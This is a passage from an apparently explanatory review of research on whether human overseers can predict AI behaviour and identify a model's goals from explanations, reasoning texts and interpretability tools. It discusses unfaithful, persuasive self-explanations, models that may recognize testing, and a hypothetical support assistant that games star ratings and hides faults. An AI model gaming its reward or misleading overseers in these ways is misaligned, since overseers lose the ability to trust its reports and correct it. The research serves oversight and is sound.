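Confidence rose much more, by over a quarter of the scale's full range. Some of that rise may come from seeing the questions a second time, because everyone did the phase without explanations first. Still, the students ended up much surer of predictions that were hardly better. An overseer in this position would be less likely to ask for a second opinion, despite needing one almost as much as before.

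The students' written reasons suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and a student could apply that fact directly to a follow-up about who is guaranteed lunch. Other explanations didn't address the condition that had changed. In one case GPT-4 explained that a purchase was possible "if all conditions align", so the student couldn't learn from the explanation what would happen when one of them didn't. Some explanations made predictions worse. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, a student concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and gave up a correct prediction. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

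### Which changes the tester asks about

Hong and Roth wrote seven follow-ups for each of 50 questions. Three came from language models that had free rein. The other four changed the question in a particular way:

- A changed assumption removes an obstacle or alters a background fact. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up supposed that someone had modified them to the size, shape and weight of real pins.
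- Added context supplies one or two relevant facts.
- A changed word replaces a key term with a related one.
- A changed quantity replaces a word such as "all" with one such as "some".

The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how often the change altered the model's answer in the full set of questions, from which the researchers drew the 50.

| Type of follow-up | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain | Model's answer changed |
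|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 | −2 | 50 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 | +1 | 53 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 | 0 | 52 |
| Changed assumption | 36 | 40 | +4 | 53 |
| Added context | 76 | 82 | +6 | 35 |
| Changed word | 76 | 80 | +4 | 40 |
| Changed quantity | 82 | 84 | +2 | 40 |

With 100 predictions per type, none of the gains is distinguishable from zero or from the others. But the differences in accuracy between types are far too large to be due to chance. A tester using the same students and the same model could conclude that people predict GPT-4 well or that they do worse than a coin toss, depending on the type of follow-up.

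Part of the reason is that students did best where the model's answer changed least often. Someone who always predicted "same answer as before" would get about 60–65% on the last three types without knowing anything about the model, and many students reasoned this way when the two questions were similar. Questions that change an assumption are closer to what an overseer needs, because they test whether the apparent reason for an answer is the real one. Students scored 36% on these, so they were usually wrong about what would change GPT-4's answer.

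The scoring rule also affects how much explanations appear to help. When Hong and Roth gave the test to AI models instead of people, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger predictor and 30 for a weaker one. But the AI predictors could decline to answer, which counted as wrong, and much of their gain came from attempting questions they had previously declined. The students had to answer every question, so their two-point gain is not comparable.

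*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes several bad ways to choose follow-up questions. Inserting random words produces questions that nobody would ask. A question too different from the original tests something other than the explanation. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a person would also have to know how much it thinks a dollar bill weighs.

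They also criticize the common practice of changing one detail at a time, because it misses details that matter only in combination. But changing one detail is also the clearest way to find out whether that detail matters. A tester can do both, starting with single changes and then combining the ones that had an effect.

No set of follow-ups suits every purpose, so Chen and colleagues recommend that users and developers decide which ones matter for their application. For the internet company, these would be the changes most likely to turn a good refund into a bad one or make the assistant hide a fault.

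### Reading the model's reasoning

Many newer models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and an overseer might hope to find the causes of the answer there. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a passage influenced a later sentence.

The researchers took the reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote for 15 simple school mathematics problems. To find out what influenced a given sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target sentence again. If the target sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They turned off randomness in the model's output, so only the deletion could have caused the change. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a target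 sentence, four earlier sentences of which only one had influenced it, and the beginning of what the model wrote when the influential one was deleted.

People chose correctly 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a detectable difference, and people who took longer over a question did no better on it. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 figure is reliably below chance, so people had a consistent but mistaken idea of how its reasoning worked.

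In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that had influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," but a reader would naturally pick the sentence that restates the problem and includes the 60-metre figure.

This example also shows a limit of the result, because removing a remark like that changes what the model writes next but not necessarily the solution. In another problem, when a sentence about breaking the problem into parts was removed, the model wrote a similar one in its place. The test therefore counts influences on the order and wording of the reasoning, which an overseer can usually ignore. It gives good reason to doubt that people can follow how a model gets from one sentence to the next, but it doesn't show whether they would also miss the consideration that decided a refund.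 To test that, the tester would have to delete that consideration and see whether the refund changed.

### Whether self-explanations inform or only persuade

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is the strongest evidence that self-explanations contain useful information. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven sets of yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Five AI models then predicted each tested model's answers to follow-up cases, with and without seeing its explanation of its original answer. Nearly all of the follow-up cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two details.

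A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. That is 9.6 of a possible 27.5 points, or a normalized gain of 35%. Across all 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

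Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalized gain for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other four families showed smaller drops. So models' explanations do seem to contain some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but roughly nine tenths of the benefit was available without it.

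The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against treating self-explanations as genuine introspection, partly because models may produce coherent rationales that are wrong or that tell users what they want to hear. It also criticizes existing tests of whether explanations are faithful to the model's real reasoning. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so one mismatch doesn't prove that an explanation was false. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this matters for two of their models. A perfect predictor that knew each model's most common answers would have achieved normalized gains of 78% and 91%, compared with 36% and 35% with explanations. So randomness explains some of the shortfall, but not most of it. An overseer's test can allow for randomness by running each follow-up several times.

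A more serious problem is that some explanations consistently lead predictors to the wrong answer. For 6% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, all five predictors had the explanation and were still wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

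Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average normalized gain of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. They made predictions of Gemma 3 12B's moral choices considerably worse. Mayne and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in too many ways to say why the results vary. The result is still discouraging for anyone trying to learn a model's objective, because choices between competing values are closer to that problem than medical classification is.

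The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible, because an explanation can contain information that a reader fails to use. Mayne and colleagues' predictors were all AI models, and the stronger ones gained about five points, while the weaker ones gained 11 or 12. Hong and Roth's students gained two points, which may be chance, on different questions and with an older model. These two studies don't show whether people are worse than AI models at using explanations or the students had less useful ones.

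In the meantime, it seems reasonable for an overseer to treat a self-explanation as a prediction to check. If the support assistant says it restarted the line because that was the quickest way to restore service, it should book a repair instead when the customer mentions that three restarts have already failed. The overseer can run that chat to see whether it does. This only catches errors in what the explanation covers, though. For example, GPT-5.2's stated principle gave a reader no reason to try swapping the men and women.

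## Can an AI stand in for the person being tested?

In many recent studies of explanations, including work by Mayne and colleagues, a language model reads the explanation and makes the predictions in place of human participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reasons. Recruiting people takes time and money, experts such as doctors are hard to get, and small groups give inconsistent results. A language model can take the same test thousands of times, and researchers can cheaply rerun the test with one detail changed.

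The internet company could use this method to choose which explanations to show its support agents. It would have a language model predict the assistant's replies with each kind of explanation, then pick the kind that raised accuracy most. But this measures how useful the explanation is to the language model, and a support agent might skim, misread or ignore it. *ConSim* (2025) compares explanations in this way, and treats AI predictors as an approximation that can justify paying for a study with people but can't replace one.

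### Checking whether the information is there

SimEvals, from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), has the more modest aim of checking whether the material participants will see contains enough information to answer the questions.

1. The researchers record exactly what a participant would see for each question, such as a case, the model's output and an explanation, and pair it with the correct answer.
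2. They train a program, usually a small neural network, to get from the material to the answer.
3. They test the program on new questions.

If the program does well, the material is sufficient for the task. The program doesn't imitate a person, so its score doesn't predict how well people will do.

In one experiment, a model predicted the price of a piece of furniture from its height $h$ and length $l$, and the question was whether the price would rise if the piece were longer. The researchers generated the prices from the formula

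$$\text{price} = 30 \pm \left[(h - h^*)^2 - (l - l^*)^2\right],$$

where the sign and the turning points $h^*$ and $l^*$ varied from question to question. With a plus sign, the price rises with length up to $l^*$ and then falls. With a minus sign, it does the opposite.

Some participants also saw a score for each measurement. LIME fits a straight line to the model's outputs near the given case, so a positive score for length means that a slightly longer piece would cost more. SHAP divides the difference between this price and the average price among the measurements. Length can account for part of a piece's high price even if making the piece longer would lower the price, so a SHAP score doesn't show how a change in length would affect the price. GAM scores come from a model that adds up a separate effect for each measurement.

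The table gives accuracy in per cent. Twenty people took each version of the test, after 15 practice questions.

| Explanation | Program, 16 practice questions | Program, 1,000 practice questions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5 | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| SHAP | 52.5 | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| GAM | 53.5 | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| None | 55.6 | 60.3 | 48.6 |

The program picked out LIME, the one explanation that helped people. It also picked out the more helpful explanations when the task was to tell whether a model's training data contained a particular error, but this time LIME was the worst of the three. The program found the error 100% of the time with SHAP or GAM and 75.9% of the time with LIME, while people scored 67.4% with SHAP, 64.4% with GAM and 48.0% with LIME. So SimEvals seems to be a good way to decide which explanations are worth testing on people, and the choice depends on the task.

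### Why people don't use all of it

With LIME, the program answered almost every furniture question correctly, while people missed three in ten. People's lack of practice explains little of the gap, because the program scored 94.5% after about as many practice questions as people had.

People's scores with LIME also varied twice as much as their scores with SHAP. Chen, Johnson and colleagues think that many participants, but not all, learned how to use the LIME score. The average of 69% would result if about two in five had learned the rule perfectly and the rest were guessing. A company that saw only the average might conclude that its overseers all understood the model moderately well, when only a minority understood it.

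People in pilot studies also struggled when each item had three or more measurements, so the final version had two. When the pilot instructions defined the scores more fully, many people took the definition to mean that a positive score for length always implies a higher price for a longer item. That rule is wrong for SHAP, but they applied it instead of learning from the practice questions.

A program can also miss information that people can use. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a program based on decision trees, the new program scored 48% with LIME after 16 practice questions and 99.6% after 64. Anyone who stopped at 16 would have rejected LIME, the only explanation that helped. A low score therefore shows only that one program failed to learn from the material.

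### How closely AI predictors match people

Language models might be better substitutes, since they have learned from human writing and can follow the same instructions as a participant. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues gave seven of them the tasks from an earlier study of explanations, on a familiar subject (whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving) and an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical is safe). The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but some matched people better than others, and the results also depended on whether a model could see its own earlier answers.

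An AI stand-in can more easily match people on which explanation is better than on how much better it is. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) had language models rate the accuracy of political headlines, with and without feedback from an AI. Some models reproduced the direction of the effects found in people, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* and found that the model did not simulate their behaviour accurately. Neither study tested oversight, but an exaggerated effect would be a problem there too, because a company might rely on an explanation that barely helps its staff.

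The most relevant evidence comes from Hong and Roth, who gave two AI predictors the same follow-up questions as their 28 students. The weaker predictor, GPT-3.5, made yes/no predictions that matched the students' 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger one, GPT-4.1, matched the students about 57% of the time.

These rates are lower than they sound, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. If one predictor is right with probability $p$, another with probability $q$, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

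$$\text{expected agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

With explanations, the students were right 63% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right about 86% of the time when it gave an answer, though that figure comes from a larger set of questions. The formula then gives about 60%, almost exactly the observed rate. This rough check gives no sign that the AI and the students tended to make the same mistakes. A company that wants to know where its overseers will go wrong would learn little from testing such an AI in their place.

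*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways to deal with the mismatch. Researchers can adjust the AI until its answers look like people's, or they can test some people as well and correct the AI's results statistically. For example, suppose an explanation raises an AI's accuracy by 12 points on 1,000 questions. People also answer 100 of those questions, and on these the AI gains 10 points and people gain 3. The AI's gain is 7 points larger than people's, so a simple correction subtracts 7 from 12 and estimates that people would gain 5 points on the full set. Hullman and colleagues favour correction because it gives valid results under explicit assumptions, but it saves money only if the AI's answers predict people's reasonably well.

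### Why stronger predictors gain less

Hong and Roth found that explanations raised the weaker AI's accuracy about twice as much as the stronger one's. They say this is because the stronger AI already predicted fairly well without explanations and had less room to improve.

The weaker predictor also generally declined more questions than the stronger one when it didn't see GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, and declined questions counted as wrong. On the follow-ups that added context, for example, it attempted 67% of questions without the reasoning and 95% with it, so its overall accuracy rose by 21.5 points, even though its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell slightly, from 89% to 86%. The stronger predictor already attempted 96% without the reasoning, and its overall accuracy rose by one point with it.

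How much an explanation helps therefore depends on which AI receives it, so a tester cannot use just any AI to measure its value. The value may also vary between people, since a new support agent might learn a lot from an explanation that adds nothing for a colleague who has watched the assistant for a year.

### Influential passages or the model's own reasons

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a later study without human participants, compared two kinds of explanation. Feature attributions identify the parts of a text that most influenced a model's answer. A separate program finds these parts by altering the text and measuring how the output changes. Self-generated rationales are the model's own explanations, given either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a justification afterwards.

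Three small language models answered questions about encyclopedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without being given an explanation of the first answer. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions when the explanation was included, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
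|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word or short phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Influential text, reworded by an AI | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

When GPT-5-mini read Llama's step-by-step reasoning, it gained 24.0 points at predicting Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points at predicting the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit was thus useful for predicting any of the models, so the gain from step-by-step reasoning doesn't establish that it reveals the most about a model. In one case, the reasoning helped GPT-5-mini read the passage by pointing out that the text mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer about when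 the Eastern one was founded.

The reworded explanations show another limit of AI predictors. GPT-5-mini gained little from smoother prose, but a tired person might find it much easier to use than a stiff template. Hong and Roth do not establish how closely results like theirs match human understanding.

In a second test, they trained a small "student" model to copy each original model's answers, sometimes with the explanations as extra training material. Step-by-step reasoning helped in both tests. For the feature attributions, results on the two tests were weakly or even negatively related, so an explanation that helps someone who has it in front of them may not help them learn how the model behaves in general.

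### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers often test explanations by planting a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, so that they know what influenced the model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. Most of their prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

1. They ran a model 30 times on each prompt.
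2. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes, running the model another 30 times on each edited version.
4. An AI judge checked whether the experiments supported the investigator's explanation.

For example, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite the names, the function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. Showing Gemma only the function made almost no difference, so the surrounding code did not cause the error.

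The researchers turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. If $r$ is the share of responses that show the behaviour, the measured change is

$$\Delta = |r_{\text{edited}} - r_{\text{original}}|.$$

The researchers counted a claim as true if $\Delta$ was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. Renaming the parameters produced a change of 83 points. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each described an edit the investigator had thought worth trying.

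An AI predictor then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one of three interpretability tools, which read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

- An activation oracle answers questions about the activations in plain language.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen point in the text.
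- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into features, each with a short label.

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
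| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also did not help Opus predict a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls or showing more of the activations made no difference.

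The predictors took the tools' output into account, but it usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the autoencoder, Opus had leaned towards the correct answer.

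The same kinds of tools clearly helped AI investigators in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model and it often left traces unrelated to the prompt. Both results can be correct, because the tests require different knowledge. An investigator looking for a hidden behaviour has to notice something out of place, whereas predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing which of several ordinary details the behaviour depends on. A tool's success at exposing a planted objective therefore gives an engineer no good reason to expect it to show whether a customer's threat to leave caused a refund.

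Karvonen and colleagues also tested models' own explanations, but their results were less encouraging than those of Mayne and colleagues. Ordinary self-explanations did not improve predictions. Models trained on the investigators' findings gave explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since their study covered odd behaviour in open-ended conversations and Mayne and colleagues mostly studied classifications of tabular data.

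The researchers acknowledge that nobody needs these predictions for their own sake, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They offer the test as a proxy for questions that can't be settled that way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognized, without saying so, that it was being tested. Failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones, but the two may differ in important ways. All three tools read activations, so the results don't cover methods that trace the computation. The predictors also couldn't alter the prompt or the model's internals, because that would have meant running the experiment. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running it, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

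Every predictor was an AI, so the study also doesn't show whether the tools would help a person. Someone who found the conversation hard to follow might benefit from a description that Opus didn't need, or might be misled by it, as Gemini apparently was.

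## Can the overseer say which goal the model is pursuing?

An overseer can predict the support assistant's replies and still be wrong about its goal. In a goal-identification test, the overseer sees some of the assistant's behaviour, or an explanation of it, and chooses the assistant's goal from a list of options such as solving customers' problems, earning high ratings or keeping chats short. A correct choice is more useful than a correct prediction because it also applies to chats that nobody has tried. But the tester has to know the right answer, and nobody knows for sure what an assistant trained on star ratings has learned to pursue.

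Researchers usually get around this by training agents specially for the test. Gyevnar and Towers describe how to do so in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

1. The researchers write several reward functions, $R_1, \dots, R_N$, for the same environment.
2. They train a separate agent on each one.
3. They pick an agent at random and show the participant a situation, with an explanation of the agent's behaviour in it.
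4. The participant chooses the agent's goal from $N$ plain-language descriptions.

Someone who guesses will be right $1/N$ of the time. The explanation can't mention the goal, since that would give away the answer.

Gyevnar and Towers list naming an agent's overall goal among several measures of what people can do with an explanation. Another is predicting the agent's next action, which is of little use when an agent takes thousands of actions to achieve anything. People could also name the agent's sub-goal for its next few actions, but there is no agreed way to establish what that sub-goal really is. The list also includes finding a change to the situation that would alter the agent's action, and the time people take to answer. When people work alongside an agent, testers can measure how much the team achieves and how often its members get in each other's way.

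### Four agents playing Ms. Pac-Man

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran this test with the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents:

- One earned a point for each dot it ate.
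- One earned a point for each energy pill and each blue ghost.
- One earned half a point for every moment it stayed alive.
- One lost half a point for every moment it stayed alive, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

One hundred people recruited online each answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. The researchers paired each of 20 game situations with all four agents, so people could not infer the goal from the situation alone. The table shows, for each kind of explanation, how often people chose the right goal and how many of the 100 got at least three of the four questions right.

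| Explanation | Correct (%) | People with 3 or 4 right |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0 | 44 |
| Rewards the agent expects over its next 40 steps | 34.9 | 9 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7 | 8 |
| Heatmap of what influenced its next action | 22.5 | 5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 5 |

Only the video helped with every goal, and it is the least like an explanation because it simply shows the agent playing. With either of the two explanations of a single action, people did about as well as they would have by guessing. Even the best participant identified only 9 of 16 goals.

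The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to die. People identified it 50.5% of the time and the other three about 30% of the time. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus sign could identify it without understanding anything else about it.

People found this agent harder to recognize from its behaviour. With the video, they identified it 45% of the time, but 28% of the time they thought it was after pills and ghosts, and 21% of the time they thought it was trying to survive. An agent that runs at ghosts to die may look much like one that is hunting them. Similarly, an overseer who sees the support assistant restart a line that will soon fail again could mistake this for a clumsy attempt to help.

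Towers and colleagues suspect that people are reluctant to believe that an agent wants to lose. When people saw only a description of the agent's next action, they chose "survive" for 144 of 400 answers and "lose a life" for 86. But they chose "pills and ghosts", a sensible goal, only 59 times, so reluctance can't fully explain their choices. The preference for "survive" also makes the results for that goal look better than they are. People identified the surviving agent from its next action 46.5% of the time, but someone who ignored the explanations and answered "survive" just as often would have identified it 36% of the time.

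Other confusions came from overlapping goals. With the video, people mistook the dot-eating agent for the one pursuing pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly. With the heatmap, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues think this happens when the parts of the screen that people consider important for a given goal differ from those the network relies on. If so, a heatmap can accurately show what influenced an agent and still lead people to choose the wrong goal.

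People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They felt confident or very confident about 220 of their 400 answers based on the next action, and about 28% of those were correct. They felt the same about 271 answers based on the video, and about 57% of those were correct. Yet they rated their understanding of the two explanations almost equally, at 3.50 and 3.56 out of 5. The expected rewards received the lowest ratings, despite producing the second-highest accuracy.

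The study probably underestimates what a well-prepared overseer could do. Some participants said they were confused by the task or the explanations, and four questions per explanation gave them little practice. The agents also sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly, which would mislead even a careful observer.

### Four ways to test knowledge of a reward function

Choosing one goal from a list works when each agent has a single simple goal. Many reward functions combine several features of a situation $s$, each with its own weight:

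$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

Here $\phi_1(s)$ might be the star rating and $w_1$ its weight. A person could know the features but not their weights, or know both and still be unable to predict what the agent will do. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) therefore proposes four measures.

**Free description.** People write down what they think the agent gets rewarded for. A simple score is the share of the $k$ features that they mention:

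$$\text{description} = \frac{\text{features correctly mentioned}}{k}.$$

**Choosing features.** People pick features from a list. If $H$ is the set they pick and $T$ is the true set, a natural score is the overlap:

$$\text{features} = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|H \cup T|}.$$

**Choosing the better trajectory.** A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as a whole chat. People see two and say which one the reward function would score higher:

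$$\text{trajectories} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly}}{\text{pairs shown}}.$$

**Demonstrating the best trajectory.** People act out what they think the agent should do to earn the most reward. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, score this as

$$\text{demonstration} = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)},$$

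where $\xi^*$ is the best possible trajectory, $\xi^-$ the worst and $\xi^H$ the person's. If the best path through a grid earns 10 points, the worst earns −6 and the person's earns 6, the score is $1 - 4/16 = 0.75$.

The same person can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the internet company trains a new version of the assistant on three features: the star rating, the length of the chat and the cost of any credit. An overseer picks the length of the chat, politeness and whether the problem was solved. The two lists contain five different features and share one, so the score is $1/5 = 0.2$.

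The tester then shows the overseer ten pairs of chats. In nine pairs, the chat that solved the problem politely also got more stars, so the overseer correctly says that the reward function would score it higher. In the tenth, one chat books a repair for the bad wiring and the other restarts the line and collects five stars. The overseer wrongly picks the repair and scores 0.9 overall.

Both scores are accurate. The overseer can rank ordinary chats but doesn't know what the ranking depends on. A company that used only the trajectory test would conclude that the overseer understood the reward function well, even though the overseer's one mistake was on the kind of chat where understanding it matters most.

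This kind of gap seems to be common. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed four such measures statistically and found two separate components: how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and how closely the resulting behaviour matches.

### Describing an agent's goal in one's own words

A list of goals gives people a hint that overseers don't normally get. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), 124 students with no training in AI had to describe an agent's method in their own words. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and chose which of several objects to attack. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points for damage to its own side.

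The students predicted 14 of the agent's decisions, each before seeing it. One group saw only the game. A second also saw heatmaps of what had influenced the agent, and a third saw the game with bars showing how much reward of each kind the agent expected from each possible action. The fourth group saw both heatmaps and bars.

The researchers scored the descriptions on four points: that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Students who saw both the bars and the heatmaps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither. Scores also differed significantly between all students who saw the bars and all who didn't, but the same comparison for heatmaps was inconclusive.

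The 124 students spent up to two hours studying the agent, but when asked how it worked, only 46 wrote that it was trying to maximize its score, and 36 of those had seen the bars. Some of the others may have thought this too obvious to mention, which is a general weakness of asking people to describe something in their own words.

Even fewer students, only eight, noticed a flaw in the agent. During training it sometimes acted at random, which occasionally meant attacking its own side, and it learned to predict penalties for this. After training, it no longer acted at random but still predicted the penalties. All eight students had seen the bars. The flaw appeared mainly in the agent's estimates and not in its choices, so students who saw only the game had little chance of finding it.

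Students who saw the bars reported significantly higher mental demand than students who saw only heatmaps. At three of the 14 decisions, students who saw both bars and heatmaps made the least accurate predictions of any group, and students with no explanation made the most accurate. One student with no explanation correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while another who saw both explanations tried to combine several factors and got it wrong. Explanations that help people describe an objective can therefore make it harder for them to predict a particular action.

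### Complicated rewards are harder to understand

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) varied the number of features in a reward function and compared several ways of explaining it. With more features, people reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Telling them the reward function directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of the information increased their workload. When there were many features, grouping related ones together reduced the workload and helped people understand the reward better than any other method except telling them directly.

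A later experiment by Sanneman and colleagues shows why the choice of groups matters. People planned a path through a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward. They saw a heatmap that divided the grid into one to eight regions. Some heatmaps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others grouped them by something irrelevant, such as their column. The researchers measured how badly each heatmap predicted the real rewards, and called this distortion.

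People understood the reward much less as distortion increased. The table shows the correlations between understanding and distortion for 45 participants. A value of −1 would mean that understanding always fell as distortion rose.

| | Rewards fall smoothly from one square | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the features by importance | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| Demonstrating the best path | −0.63 | −0.68 |

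Heatmaps that carried more information also went with a higher workload. This relationship was clear for the random grid but not significant for the smooth one, although it was significant for the two combined.

In a second experiment, the reward depended on the colour of the samples that people collected. Less distorted heatmaps were still associated with better rankings of the features, but no longer with better paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the colour heatmaps were harder to use. An overseer may similarly know that the assistant optimizes for ratings but fail to see what that implies in a particular chat.

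### Working backwards from behaviour

In these reward experiments, people received at least some information about the reward itself. Someone overseeing the support assistant usually sees only its chats and has to work backwards from them to its objective. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested people in both directions, using simple robot tasks such as moving a suitcase.

Fifteen people saw a stated objective and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time when the objective was a list of facts to make true, and 91% when it was a table of rewards. Another 15 people watched a video and had to write an objective that would produce the behaviour it showed. Only 18% of their lists of facts and 47% of their reward tables would have done so.

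People often included an intermediate step in the goal. For example, when the robot picked up the suitcase, carried it and put it down, they listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal. When the researchers changed the videos to highlight facts that stopped being true, people got 73% of goals and 67% of reward tables right, though only five people took part in this version.

Some of the difference between the two directions comes from the format, because choosing one of three videos is easier than writing an objective from scratch. The improvement with clearer videos suggests that people can infer an objective from behavior reasonably well when they can see the relevant facts. But these tasks had only six or seven facts and a robot that always behaved optimally, and an overseer reading the assistant's chats has neither advantage.

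### Which cases separate one goal from another

If the support assistant's two possible goals, solving problems and earning ratings, lead to the same reply in 95 of 100 chats, an overseer who has the wrong goal in mind scores 95% overall but 0% on the five where the replies differ. A short random test could easily miss this mistake, because 20 randomly chosen chats have a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, chance of including none that separate the goals. The tester needs 59 chats for a 95% chance of including at least one.

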